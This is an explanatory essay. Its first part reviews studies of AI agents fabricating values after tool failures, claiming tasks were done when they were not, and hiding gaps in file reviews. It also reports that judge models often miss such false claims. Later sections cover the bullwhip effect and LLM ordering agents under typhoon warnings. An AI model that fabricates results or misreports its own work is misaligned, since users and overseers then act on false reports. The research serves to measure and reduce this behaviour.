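In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts it could get only from a tool, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. They forced the model to call the tool and made the tool return something useless. In 14.1% of 688 tests, the model gave an answer that the researchers class as dishonest. Nearly all of these answers presented a value that the tool's reply could not support, though some of them repeated unreadable text as if it were the balance rather than inventing a number. One answer gave no value but blamed a made-up policy or restriction.

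When the tool reported success but had blacked out the value, 45% of the model's 86 answers were dishonest, compared with none of its 172 answers when the tool reported an error.

The researchers added several lines to the prompt requiring the model to print the retrieval status as OK or FAILED before answering, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. Dishonest answers fell from 97 to 6 in 688, or 0.9%. An instruction to verify the tool's output, with no explicit way to declare a failure, lowered the rate only to 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needed a permitted alternative to answering. However, every tool call in these tests failed, so the tests don't show how often the status instruction would make a model reject a good result. The main findings also come from one model, which newer ones have overtaken.

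Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models longer tasks with real files and databases. In 17.3% of 2,100 runs with a planned tool fault, the agent ended by stating a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate was 38.3% when the tool returned incomplete or degraded data. In one example, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750 because the tool had returned only half of the rows.

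That agent added its rows correctly and invented nothing, but it assumed that it had all of them. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, in which an agent accepts faulty data at first sight and builds its answer on them. Telling the agents to report missing data and never to invent values lowered the overall rate to 13.7%, but it did not help when the data were partial, because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed.

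Written reasoning helped in these tasks. When the agents acted without it, the share of runs with fabricated answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Together with the software study, this suggests that reasoning helps when an agent uses it to question a result, but does harm when the agent uses it as a substitute for obtaining a result.

### Claims about work that nobody did

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted cases of false success, in which an agent claims that a task is done when the state of the system shows otherwise. Many came from tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and the final state of the system is compared with the correct one. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of those failures (36% of failures and 6% of all runs) the agent's closing message claimed success. In 753 other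 failures, the agent said it could not finish or handed the customer to someone else. The rest were unclear.

The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why an action should have worked without checking whether it had. The share also varied by setting, from 45% for the airline and 47% for the shop to 3% for the telephone company. In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, which may have exposed false claims early. But Advani had only one such setting, with 15 cases of false success, and it differed from the others in more than one way.

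The figure is higher in AppWorld, a test in which agents handle everyday tasks in apps for email, payments and music. Agents recorded an explicit verdict on their own work in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of those, or 76%, the verdict was "success". This excludes runs that stopped without a verdict. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which date from 2023 and 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

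A second model reading the transcript was a poor safeguard. Advani asked five models to judge tau2-bench runs, using several prompts. Given one false success and one real success, the best combination of model and prompt would have picked out the false one only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier based on the words in the closing message reached about 83% on unfamiliar tasks. The judging models tended to accept confident closing language as evidence that the work was done.

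Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found similar claims from much newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code for a payments service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and used the tool records to identify which files each agent had looked at. Every set was small enough for the model to take in at once. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

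Even by that lenient standard, 774 of 1,140 reviews (68%) missed at least one file:

| What the agent reported | Incomplete reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed full coverage | 409 | 53% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 28% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 20% |

Smyth and colleagues call the reviews in the first two rows misleading. By that measure, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

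The files also contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 77%, but their users knew that someone should look again. Requiring agents to share the work with subagents produced more complete reviews, but for every model tested this way, at least 83% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading.

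### False reports and false beliefs

An agent that wrongly reports a booking as confirmed may believe the booking was made, or it may only have produced the sort of report that usually follows a booking. One way to tell is to check whether its other choices also depend on the booking being real. If they do, it is reasonable to say that the agent has a false belief.

The vending-machine agent that told its worker to stock missing goods fairly clearly had a false belief. The instruction made sense only if the goods had arrived, and the agent gained nothing by pretending they had. The agent that added up half of the revenue also had a false belief, and its report matched the data it had received.

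The flight booking is harder to classify. Creating the calendar events was part of the task, so the agent might have created them even if it was not relying on the payment having gone through. Baek and colleagues also found that agents occasionally wrote that they were in a simulation, but only in this task. An agent that treats a website as a mock-up might describe the expected result without relying on it.

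The file reviews provide even less evidence about what the agents believed. Smyth and colleagues deliberately defined overclaiming as a mismatch between an agent's report and its own record of tool calls, regardless of intent. Some agents may have lost track of what they had opened. Others may have repeated a subagent's claim without checking it, which Anthropic acknowledges Opus 5 can do. Smyth and colleagues also consider it plausible that training rewarded reports that sound complete, though they did not test this. They note that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3.

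When Gemini had to declare in a status line whether the retrieval had worked, it almost always declared correctly, so the tool's reply contained the information it needed. Gemini therefore seems to be an agent that would change its answer if reminded that it had not yet observed the fact, much as people took both children into account more often when they had to write down a probability for each. This evidence is only partial, because a model that had merely learned to always return an answer would also improve once the prompt allowed it to report a failure.

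A choice with something at stake would be better evidence of what an agent believes. Suppose an agent has to get a traveller to a meeting and can reserve a seat on a later flight for a small fee before reporting on the first booking. If it is relying on that booking, it has no reason to pay the fee. If it reserves the second seat and still reports the first as confirmed, it probably does not believe its own false report.

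### What the percentages leave out

These percentages don't measure how often agents cause harm in use. Sethi and colleagues made every tool call fail. If one call in a hundred failed in practice, with the same mix of faults, a model that answered dishonestly after 14% of failures would do so in about 14 of every 10,000 calls. The harm would depend on what each answer was for. A wrong stock count might send someone to the storeroom unnecessarily, while a wrong blood test result could change a patient's treatment.

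The results also depend on the choice of tasks. Smyth and colleagues made their file reviews demanding, partly because agents did not reliably overclaim on simpler sets of files. An agent asked to check three short files might do much better. But a false report of success can do more damage than an open failure of the same size, because a customer who believes a refund is on its way has no reason to ask again.

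There is less evidence from real use. Smyth and colleagues cite Tang and others (2026), who analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found that inaccurate reports by agents about their own work made up 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. That figure is a share of the episodes, so it doesn't show how many sessions contained a false report or how many of those reports did damage.

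## How forecasts and orders distort a supply chain

The vending-machine agents sold directly to customers, so they could count their own sales. A wholesaler or factory usually sees only the orders from the firm below it, which depend on that firm's forecast and restocking as well as on what customers bought. A supplier that treats the whole order as customer demand mistakes a forecast for a fact. This mistake contributes to the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely further up the chain. The effect also has causes unrelated to this mistake, and one that is nearly its opposite.

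### The beer game

The engineer Jay Forrester developed the beer game at MIT in the late 1950s to teach students how a supply chain behaves. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they receive beer, fill the orders that have reached them, and decide how much to order. They may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1.00. Every firm starts with 12 cases in stock. Customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks, then 8 a week until the game ends.

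Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, found that a simple rule describes players' orders well:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × supply line)

Stock is negative when the firm owes beer, the supply line is the beer on order, and orders can't be negative. The player tries to correct a fraction α of any shortfall each week and takes into account a fraction β of the supply line. *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015) gives average values of 0.26 for α and 0.34 for β. The average player also moves expected demand 36% of the way towards each new order.

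In the table, all four firms follow this rule, with targets that keep them in balance until week 5. Beer arrives four weeks after a firm orders it (three at the factory), or later if the supplier has run out. The figures are rounded to whole cases.

| Week | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory brews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
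| 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| 11 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 13 | 6 |
| 13 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 9 |
| 14 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 20 | 18 |
| 16 | 8 | 11 | 17 | 22 | 22 |
| 17 | 8 | 11 | 16 | 24 | 25 |
| 18 | 8 | 11 | 16 | 26 | 28 |
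| 19 | 8 | 10 | 17 | 25 | 30 |
| 20 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 31 |
| 21 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 23 | 31 |
| 22 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 21 | 30 |
| 23 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 18 | 28 |
| 24 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 14 | 25 |
| 25 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| 26 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| 27 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 28 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The retailer ends week 5 with 8 cases in stock instead of 12. It raises its forecast to 5.4 cases and adds 1.0 to start rebuilding its stock. By week 8 it owes its customers 4 cases. The wholesaler runs out in week 9, the distributor in week 12 and the factory in week 14, so deliveries slow down and the firms order even more. In week 19 the distributor owes 57 cases. Then the extra beer arrives, and by week 29 the distributor has 81 cases in stock and has stopped ordering, although customers are still buying 8 a week.

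Real games look much the same. In Sterman's experiment, the factory's orders peaked at an average of 32 cases, around week 20.

### An order contains a forecast

In week 8 the retailer orders 10.4 cases, 7.3 to cover the sales it expects and 3.1 to help rebuild its stock. The wholesaler sees this order two weeks later and can't tell the two parts apart. It feeds the whole amount into its forecast, adds something to rebuild its own stock, and orders the total from the distributor. The retailer's forecast never goes above 8 cases a week, but the wholesaler's reaches 11, the distributor's 16 and the factory's 24, which is three times what customers are buying.

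This resembles the shop that changed "50 on order" to "50 in stock". An order shows what the customer firm has asked for this week, but it is only weak evidence of what people will buy next month. The supplier's records don't show which part of the order was a forecast.

Players seem to read orders as demand. After each game, Sterman asked them to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a curve that peaked at between 12 and 40 cases a week and then fell to between 0 and 12. Some refused to believe the real figures. Many thought better forecasts of customer demand would have helped them, although it had changed only once.

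Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, work out how much forecasting alone can amplify orders. Suppose a retailer wants its stock and goods on order to cover T weeks of average demand, where T is the lead time, and it calculates the average from the last n weeks. Each week it orders what it has just sold, plus any change in its target. When the latest week's sales, D, enter the average, the sales from n weeks earlier, D′, drop out. The target changes by T(D − D′)/n, so the order is

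(1 + T/n) D − (T/n) D′

If demand in each week is independent of demand in other weeks, the variance of the orders is the variance of demand multiplied by

(1 + T/n)² + (T/n)² = 1 + 2T/n + 2T²/n²

With a lead time of 4 weeks and a forecast that averages the last 8 weeks of demand, the variance of the retailer's orders is at least 2.5 times the variance of demand. Orders vary more if the retailer also adjusts its safety stock. The formula sometimes gives a negative order, so the model assumes the retailer can return goods free of charge.

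Customers' average demand never changes in this case. A retailer that knew this would order what it had sold, and its orders would vary no more than its sales. The extra variation in orders comes from the retailer treating the average of eight weeks of noisy demand as if it were the true mean.

The amplification grows quickly along the chain when each firm forecasts from the orders it receives. If all four firms use the same rule, with T at 4 and n at 8, the variance of their orders is 2.5, 7.4, 24 and 83 times the variance of customer demand. If all four instead forecast from what customers buy, the factory's figure falls from 83 to 13. Sharing sales data removes most of the amplification in this example, but much remains because the total lead time is long.

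### Forgetting goods already on order

The average player gave the supply line only about a third as much weight as stock. Someone who wants 30 cases and has 10 in stock and 20 on order doesn't need to order more. A player who forgets the 20 on order will order 20 more. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

Sterman's players gave too little weight to goods that had been ordered but not delivered, the opposite of the mistake made by the shop that promised its 50 units before they arrived. A firm is right to count goods on order in full when deciding how much more to order, at least if they are likely to arrive, but wrong to do so when deciding what to promise customers for today. It therefore needs to keep one figure for stock on hand and another that includes goods on order.

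Running the example again with β at 1, and targets that again start the chain in balance, shows how much the forgetting matters:

| Highest weekly order | Average player (β = 0.34) | Supply line counted in full (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 11 | 9 |
| Wholesaler | 17 | 10 |
| Distributor | 26 | 10 |
| Factory | 31 | 11 |

The firms in the second run still read orders as demand, so misreading orders would by itself produce only a small part of the swing in the first run. Most of the swing depends on players forgetting what they have ordered.

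Even that small part is only partly a mistake. Sterman points out in a later paper that when demand rises unexpectedly, stock must fall until production catches up. Suppose a manufacturer's orders rise from 10,000 to 11,000 units a week, and it needs four weeks to change its output. It loses 4,000 units of stock and must then make more than 11,000 a week for a time to replace them. Its suppliers will see a larger rise than it did, however well it plans. Repeated swings are avoidable, and in Sterman's model they occur only when managers at least partly ignore the delay.

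The experiment's data come from 11 games with 44 players, including students and executives. Sterman had records of 48 games but discarded those with serious bookkeeping errors, which tended to be the worst played. Even in the games he kept, teams' costs averaged ten times what the same rule could have achieved with better settings. The rule explained 71% of the variation in players' orders.

Two of the factory players show the difference the supply line makes. One ignored it and tried to make up about two-thirds of any shortage each week. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, this player raised production from 4 to 50. The other counted the supply line in full and corrected about a third of any shortage each week. Although the distributor's orders reached 50 in that game, the factory's production varied less than those orders did.

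The players' large orders can't be explained entirely as a reasonable response to uncertainty about the pattern of customer demand. Croson and Donohue (2006) tested this in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* by telling every player the distribution of demand in advance. Orders still varied more further up the chain, and players still gave too little weight to goods on order.

It is less clear how often real firms make this mistake. Sterman thinks it "not credible" that individual managers forget what they have ordered, and suspects that the problem arises across whole industries. When rents are high, for example, each property developer knows about its own building site but may not know how much its competitors are building. But inexperience is probably not the main reason for the players' results. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*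 (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), in which language models play the game, cites several studies where managers did about as well as students.

### Why sensible firms amplify demand

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, argue that the bullwhip effect can occur even if every firm behaves rationally. They start with a retailer whose demand follows a stable pattern, whose supplier never runs out, who pays nothing extra to place an order, and whose purchase price never changes. This retailer should replace what it sells, so its orders vary as much as its sales. Dropping these conditions one at a time gives four causes of the effect.

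The first cause is updating forecasts. In the model, part of any rise in demand carries over into the next week. If half of it does and goods take three weeks to arrive, the retailer's best orders have about 2.8 times the variance of its sales. The retailer has weighed the evidence properly and would order the same amount if reminded that the rise might not last, so it isn't treating its forecast as a fact. The supplier may still make a mistake if it treats the larger order as a rise in sales of the same size. Lee and colleagues call the result "double forecasting".

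Another cause is batching, when firms place occasional large orders instead of frequent small ones. Suppose ten shops each sell exactly 10 units a day and order once every five days. If they all order on Monday, the supplier receives orders for 500 units that day and none for the rest of the week. If two different shops order each day, the supplier receives orders for 100 units every day. In the 1990s, some manufacturers received more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week.

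Changing prices have a similar effect. A shop that expects a discount to end will buy several weeks' stock while it lasts and then stop ordering. A companion article by the same researchers, *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, reports an estimate that 80% of transactions between grocery manufacturers and distributors involved buying ahead in this way. Companies can batch orders or buy ahead without mistaking a forecast for a fact, but a supplier that extrapolated from Monday's 500 units would be making that mistake.

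The remaining cause is rationing, when customers ask for more than they need because they expect to receive only part of it.

Sterman replies that the beer game has no bulk discounts, no price changes and no customers competing for the same beer, yet still produces large swings. Of the rational causes, only forecast updating could apply in the game, and Croson and Donohue's experiment greatly weakens that explanation. Outside the laboratory, the two accounts are compatible, because a real firm can have good reasons to order in batches and still lose track of stock it has ordered but not yet received.

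### Ordering more than you want

Suppose a manufacturer can make only half of the printers its resellers need and divides them in proportion to orders. A reseller that needs 100 printers would receive only 50 if it ordered 100, so it orders 200. If all the resellers double their orders, each still receives half of what it needs, but the manufacturer now has orders for twice as many printers as people want. When supply improves, the resellers cancel the extra orders.

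The resellers know they don't need 200 printers, but the manufacturer makes a mistake if it expands its factory as though those orders were sales. It would probably build less if someone reminded it that its customers can still cancel.

When Hewlett-Packard couldn't meet demand for its LaserJet III printer and rationed supplies, orders surged. Its managers couldn't tell which orders were real. When rationing ended, many resellers cancelled their orders, and Lee and colleagues put the cost of the surplus stock and unnecessary capacity in the millions of dollars. In the 1980s, computer makers who feared a shortage of memory chips placed the same order with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first, and cancelled the others.

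The best-known case is Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, which wrote off about $2.25 billion of excess inventory in 2001. Its products had been scarce during the internet boom, and some customers had placed duplicate orders to be sure of getting them. Cisco had meanwhile committed to buying large quantities of components. Real demand also collapsed when the boom ended, so duplicate orders can explain only part of the loss.

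Memory chips are scarce again in 2026, mainly because AI data centres are buying so many. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports that the contract price of one common chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory products, said that his suppliers were delivering less than they had contracted to and that his company was buying the rest on the open market at a premium of 30–50%.

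Buyers have placed duplicate orders under these conditions before, but that doesn't show they are doing so now. Team Group's extra purchases replace chips that didn't arrive. They would become duplicates only if the missing chips were delivered later and the company no longer needed them. There is also some evidence against double ordering. Apple has reportedly cut its component orders for one range of phones, and SK Hynix, a leading chipmaker, has long-term agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. If those agreements are hard to cancel, customers have less reason to exaggerate their needs. The claim that double orders are inflating the market is therefore conjecture. A wave of cancellations when supply improves would support it, as would a large gap between the number of chips firms buy and the number they use.

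A surplus could follow even without duplicate orders. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028 and warns that earlier memory booms ended when new supply arrived. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the possibility of overcapacity. Factories under construction are a supply line too, and each chipmaker may underestimate how much its competitors are about to add.

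### How common the effect is

Examples such as Hewlett-Packard's printers don't show how often firms amplify demand. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (2007), by Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, used data on whole US industries to compare the variance of what each industry took in or produced with the variance of what it sold. Wholesale industries generally amplified demand, but most retail and manufacturing industries did not.

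Bray and Mendelson reached a different conclusion in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (2012). Using data on 4,689 public US companies from 1974 to 2008, they found that about two-thirds amplified the variability of demand. The average amplification was about 16% of that variability, much less than in the beer game, and it fell by a third after 1994.

Adding firms together can hide amplification. Suppose two firms each sell 100 units a month, and one orders 150 and then 50 while the other orders 50 and then 150. Both are amplifying demand, but their combined orders stay at 200. The industry total is still the better guide for a supplier that serves many such firms, because the swings in their orders partly cancel out.

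Seasonal demand can also lead a firm to vary its production less than its sales. A toy maker that sells 300 units in the last quarter and 100 in each of the others, for example, can make 150 every quarter. Cachon and his co-authors found that industries with strongly seasonal demand tended to smooth production in this way, while others tended to amplify swings in demand. A firm may smooth production for the Christmas rush, which it can foresee, and still overreact to an unexpected change in demand.

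Figures in Sterman's 2015 paper seem to support the view that the effect is widespread. Since 1950, the growth rate of US materials production has varied about one and a half times as much as that of consumer goods production. Drilling for oil and gas has fluctuated about three times as much as their production. But materials also go into machinery and buildings, and demand for those is less stable than demand for consumer goods, so the first comparison doesn't isolate what happens within a supply chain.

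### Reducing the swings

The obvious remedy for misread orders is to show suppliers what end customers are buying. By the 1990s, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Apple required resellers to provide sales data. Some manufacturers went further and took over restocking their customers' shelves, so that only one firm made the forecast. Lee and colleagues report that such arrangements commonly reduced inventories by up to 25%.

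Sales data won't help a manager who forgets what is on order. Croson and Donohue also tested a display that showed players the stock held at every stage, which reduced the swings. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) describes a large project that repeated this and other experiments at several sites and got results in line with the original findings. Shorter lead times help with both problems, because a firm has less to forecast and fewer orders to track. In Chen's formula, cutting the lead time from 4 weeks to 2 lowers the variance ratio from 2.5 to 1.6.

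Suppliers need different rules for shortages. General Motors shares out scarce cars according to each dealer's past sales, so dealers gain nothing by inflating their orders. A supplier can also limit changes to orders. Under one common contract that Lee and colleagues describe, the customer gives a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. Four weeks later it can change the figure by up to 30%, and four weeks after that it can make a final, binding change of up to 15%.

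A customer that needs 100 units but asks for 200 must therefore buy at least 119. If it asks for 168, it can still reduce its order to 100, so these limits deter only extreme exaggeration. They also hurt an honest customer that asks for 100 and then finds it can sell only 50, because it has to take about 60. Stricter limits would make orders more reliable for the supplier, but would force customers to commit when they can only forecast their own sales.

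Retailers may also be reluctant to share their sales data, because much of the benefit goes to the manufacturer. Lee and colleagues suggest that the firms could in theory split the savings, but do not specify how.

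## How AI ordering agents respond to warnings

A storm warning gives every firm in a supply chain the same forecast and probability on the same day, whereas a reseller that inflates its order in a shortage is acting on a private guess about supply. After a warning, each firm has to decide how much extra to order before anyone knows whether the storm will hit. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, November 2026) gave this decision to language-model agents. The warning raised average costs for all four models tested, though two of the increases were small enough to be due to chance.

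### A typhoon heading for the port

The simulated chain is a version of the beer game with an overseas factory, an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer. The factory's goods reach the importer through a port. If the port closes, the wholesaler and retailer can still receive goods for as long as the importer has stock. Customers buy 0 to 8 units a day, with each number equally likely, for an average of 4. An order takes two days to reach the supplier, and the goods take at least two more to arrive. Companies cannot cancel orders. Each unit in stock costs 0.5 a day, and each unit owed to a customer costs 1.

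| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11 | First warning: typhoon due around day 18, with a 50% chance of closing the port for about three days |
| 15 | Update: the chance rises to 70% or falls to 30% |
| 16 | The port authority announces whether the port will close |
| 17–19 | The port is closed, if the authority closes it |
| 20 | The port reopens but handles at most 5 units a day until the queue clears |

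The stated probabilities are accurate. The port closes in half of all cases, and in 70% of the cases where the update says 70%. Joo and colleagues based the closures on satellite records of ship arrivals at 136 ports during 240 typhoons. If the port closes, goods ordered on day 13 would arrive during the closure, on day 17, so only orders from days 11 and 12 can build up stock in time. The update comes too late for the importer to order more, but the importer can still stop ordering.

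Within each chain, the same model ran every company, with a separate agent for each. The models were Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Every day, each agent received its own stock and supply line, a record of its past orders, and all the warnings so far. It replied with an order and a one-sentence reason. Its instructions were to minimise the total cost of all four companies. Each model played through ten demand paths (sequences of daily customer purchases), with and without the warnings and with every combination of update and outcome. The researchers then weighted the costs by the probability of each combination.

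### How much extra stock is worth ordering

A three-day closure deprives the importer of 3 × 4 = 12 units. Under a 50% warning its expected loss is 6 units, while an importer that took the closure as certain would want all 12. To find out what such buffers are worth, Joo and colleagues first ran the chain with a simple ordering rule in place of the agents. Each company orders whatever brings its stock and supply line, less any backlog, up to a fixed target, and the importer raises its target while a warning is in force. Over 1,000 demand paths, the results were:

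| Importer's buffer under the 50% warning | Multiple of expected loss | Average saving from the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| 6 units | 1 | −0.9 |
| 12 units | 2 | −32.3 |

The risk of a closure adds 57.7 to this chain's expected cost, and even the best of these buffers recovers only about 11% of that. The figure of −32.3 is a rough guide to the cost of treating the closure as certain, because the rule scales its buffer with the update, to 16.8 or 7.2 units in the last row, whereas an importer certain of the closure would stay at 12.

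A buffer equal to the expected loss doesn't lower costs, even though an extra unit is as likely to be needed as not and a day's backlog costs twice as much as a day's storage. This is because the factory keeps little spare stock and takes three days to make more, so it can't fill the extra orders at once. A unit that leaves the factory three days late would reach the port on day 18, after the port has closed. When the update put the chance of closure at 70% and the port did close, the full buffer saved 41.9 in backlog at the three companies below the factory. It also added 16.0 in storage there and 13.4 in costs at the factory, leaving a net saving of 12.5. The half-size buffer saved 16.5. When the port stayed open after the same update, the full buffer cost an extra 18.0.

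An importer that covers its expected loss is acting on the mean forecast. The mean is the wrong quantity to use here, as it was for the shop that ordered for average demand, even though it makes some allowance for both outcomes.

### What the four models did

The table compares each model's chain with the simple rule using a full buffer, on the same ten demand paths. Extra orders are what all four companies ordered from day 11 to day 15 with the update at 70%, minus what they ordered over the same days without a warning.

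| Chain | Extra orders | Change in expected cost | Paths on which cost rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, full buffer | 14.0 | −2.0 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | +17.0 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | +26.3 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | +61.9 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | +169.4 | 10 of 10 |

The increases are about 3%, 4%, 7% and 16% of what the four chains cost without a warning. Only those for Opus and Sonnet are statistically significant (p = 0.002 for each, the lowest value possible with ten paths). The p-values for Sol and Terra are 0.19 and 0.56. Compared with the half-size buffer, which saved 7.8 on these paths, Sol also did significantly worse (p = 0.027), but Terra did not.

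When the update lowered the chance to 30%, the simple rule ordered 1.9 units less than normal that day to reduce its buffer. The Terra chain returned to ordering about the normal amount. Sol still ordered 0.6 units more than normal, Opus 1.6 and Sonnet 5.4. Sol and Opus had already placed most of their extra orders under the first warning, 22.7 units for Sol and 37.3 for Opus, and could not cancel them. In the 12 days after the authority announced that the port would stay open, the models' chains carried between 1.3 and 3.8 times as much surplus stock as the simple rule's chain.

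On average, the warning didn't save any of the models money, even when the port closed. After a 70% update and a closure, Terra and Sol cut their backlog costs by 32.1 and 49.2 but spent 42.2 and 54.8 more on storage. Opus cut its backlog costs by 10.1 but spent 78.0 more on storage.

Sonnet's chain ran short of stock at the importer, where it needed it most. Its wholesaler ordered more from the importer before and during the closure, which drained the importer's stock and tripled its backlog. Sonnet's agents placed only 27% of their extra orders on days 11 and 12, compared with 38–51% for the other models. From day 16 to day 19, they ordered 30.8 units more than they did in the same closure without a warning. Anything the importer ordered on those days could not arrive until the port reopened, and then it joined the queue.

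### Three explanations for the extra orders

The agents seem to have treated the closure as uncertain. An agent that considered it settled would have no reason to respond to the update, but all four models ordered more on average when the update said 70% than when it said 30%, though Terra did so on only half of the paths. Opus's importer ordered 11.8 extra units after 30%, close to the 12 or so that an importer would order if it took the warning as fact, but it ordered 15.5 after 70%. A higher stated probability went with significantly higher orders at 14 of the 16 companies. The agents' written reasons also treat the closure as open. In a typical one, Sonnet's retailer wrote that "a possible port suspension" was grounds for "a small buffer", though a written reason may not reflect how the model arrived at its order.

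Every prompt from day 11 included the 50% figure, which reminded the agents that the port might stay open, but they overordered anyway. The reminder is some evidence that the agents did not take the forecast as fact, but it is not decisive, because people in the prediction experiments also stated a probability and then ignored it. A warning of 100%, which Joo and colleagues did not include, would be a better test. If an agent ordered no more at 100% than at 50%, it would be treating even odds as a certainty.

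Excessive insurance explains more. An agent can know that the port may stay open and still pay too much to guard against a closure. The researchers worked out what the simple rule would have lost if it had ordered as much extra stock in total as each model did, with the buffer either at the importer alone or at all four companies:

| Chain | Loss from the warning | Simple rule with the same extra orders |
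|---|---|---|
| Sol | 26.3 | 13.4 to 18.0 |
| Opus | 61.9 | 42.1 to 72.6 |
| Sonnet | 169.4 | 23.0 to 36.7 |

The extra stock could therefore account for all of Opus's loss and more than half of Sol's, but less than a quarter of Sonnet's. Terra ordered about as much extra as the full buffer, so if its loss is real, overordering isn't the cause.

The agents also stocked up in the wrong places. The retailer and wholesaler ordered 7.7 extra units between them in Sol's chain, 12.4 in Sonnet's and 15.7 in Opus's, although neither company gets its goods directly through the port. Under the simple rule, when all four companies added a full buffer, the result of the warning went from roughly break-even to a loss of 62.8. The retailer's backlog shrank, but the importer's grew because its customers had taken its stock before the closure. A retailer that expects the importer to run out has a reason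 to order extra, much like the resellers who doubled their printer orders, but these agents had instructions to minimise the cost of the whole chain. Placement probably matters less than the total amount of stock, which is also far larger with four full buffers. As the table shows, moving the buffer changed the loss much less when the total stayed the same.

None of this explains most of Sonnet's loss, which seems to have more to do with the supply line, the goods ordered but not yet received. Sonnet's importer gave goods on order 27% as much weight as stock, and its wholesaler 13%. Its retailer and factory ordered more when more was already on the way. The other models' agents gave goods on order between 47% and 90% of the weight of stock, while Sterman's human players gave them 34%. Sonnet's agents had the information, since every prompt stated how much they had ordered but not received.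 Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found that DeepSeek and GPT agents also undercounted the supply line in every condition they tried of an ordinary beer game. The typhoon study included only four models, so the link between undercounting and losses is suggestive at best.

### One storm and ten paths

Every run used the same storm, with the same dates and closure length. Joo and colleagues used one wording of the prompt and set all four models to low reasoning effort. Opus averaged 146 tokens, or word fragments, of reasoning per reply, which is little for working out a stock policy. More reasoning might have led to better orders, or only to better justifications for holding buffer stock. The simple rules are not the best possible policies, so a perfect planner might gain more from the warning than those rules did.

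Ten demand paths are enough to detect a large loss but not a small one. Even the half-size buffer, whose benefit is clear over 1,000 paths, has an interval from −6.9 to 26.6 on these ten. Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. The researchers partly controlled for this by reusing an agent's earlier answer whenever it faced an identical prompt. The runs with and without warnings therefore matched until day 11, but chance differences could build up after that.

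*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) shows how large such differences can get. Three small models ran four-company supply chains, with and without a fire at the supplier's plant. Amar then repeated the fire games for one of them, GPT-6 Luna, with identical customer demand and settings. In one game, the variance of the supplier's orders was 8 times that of customer demand the first time and 134 times the second. Across three demand paths, the first set of games suggested the fire had hardly affected the factory's orders, while the second suggested it had made them about six times as variable.

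### Good averages, unreliable runs

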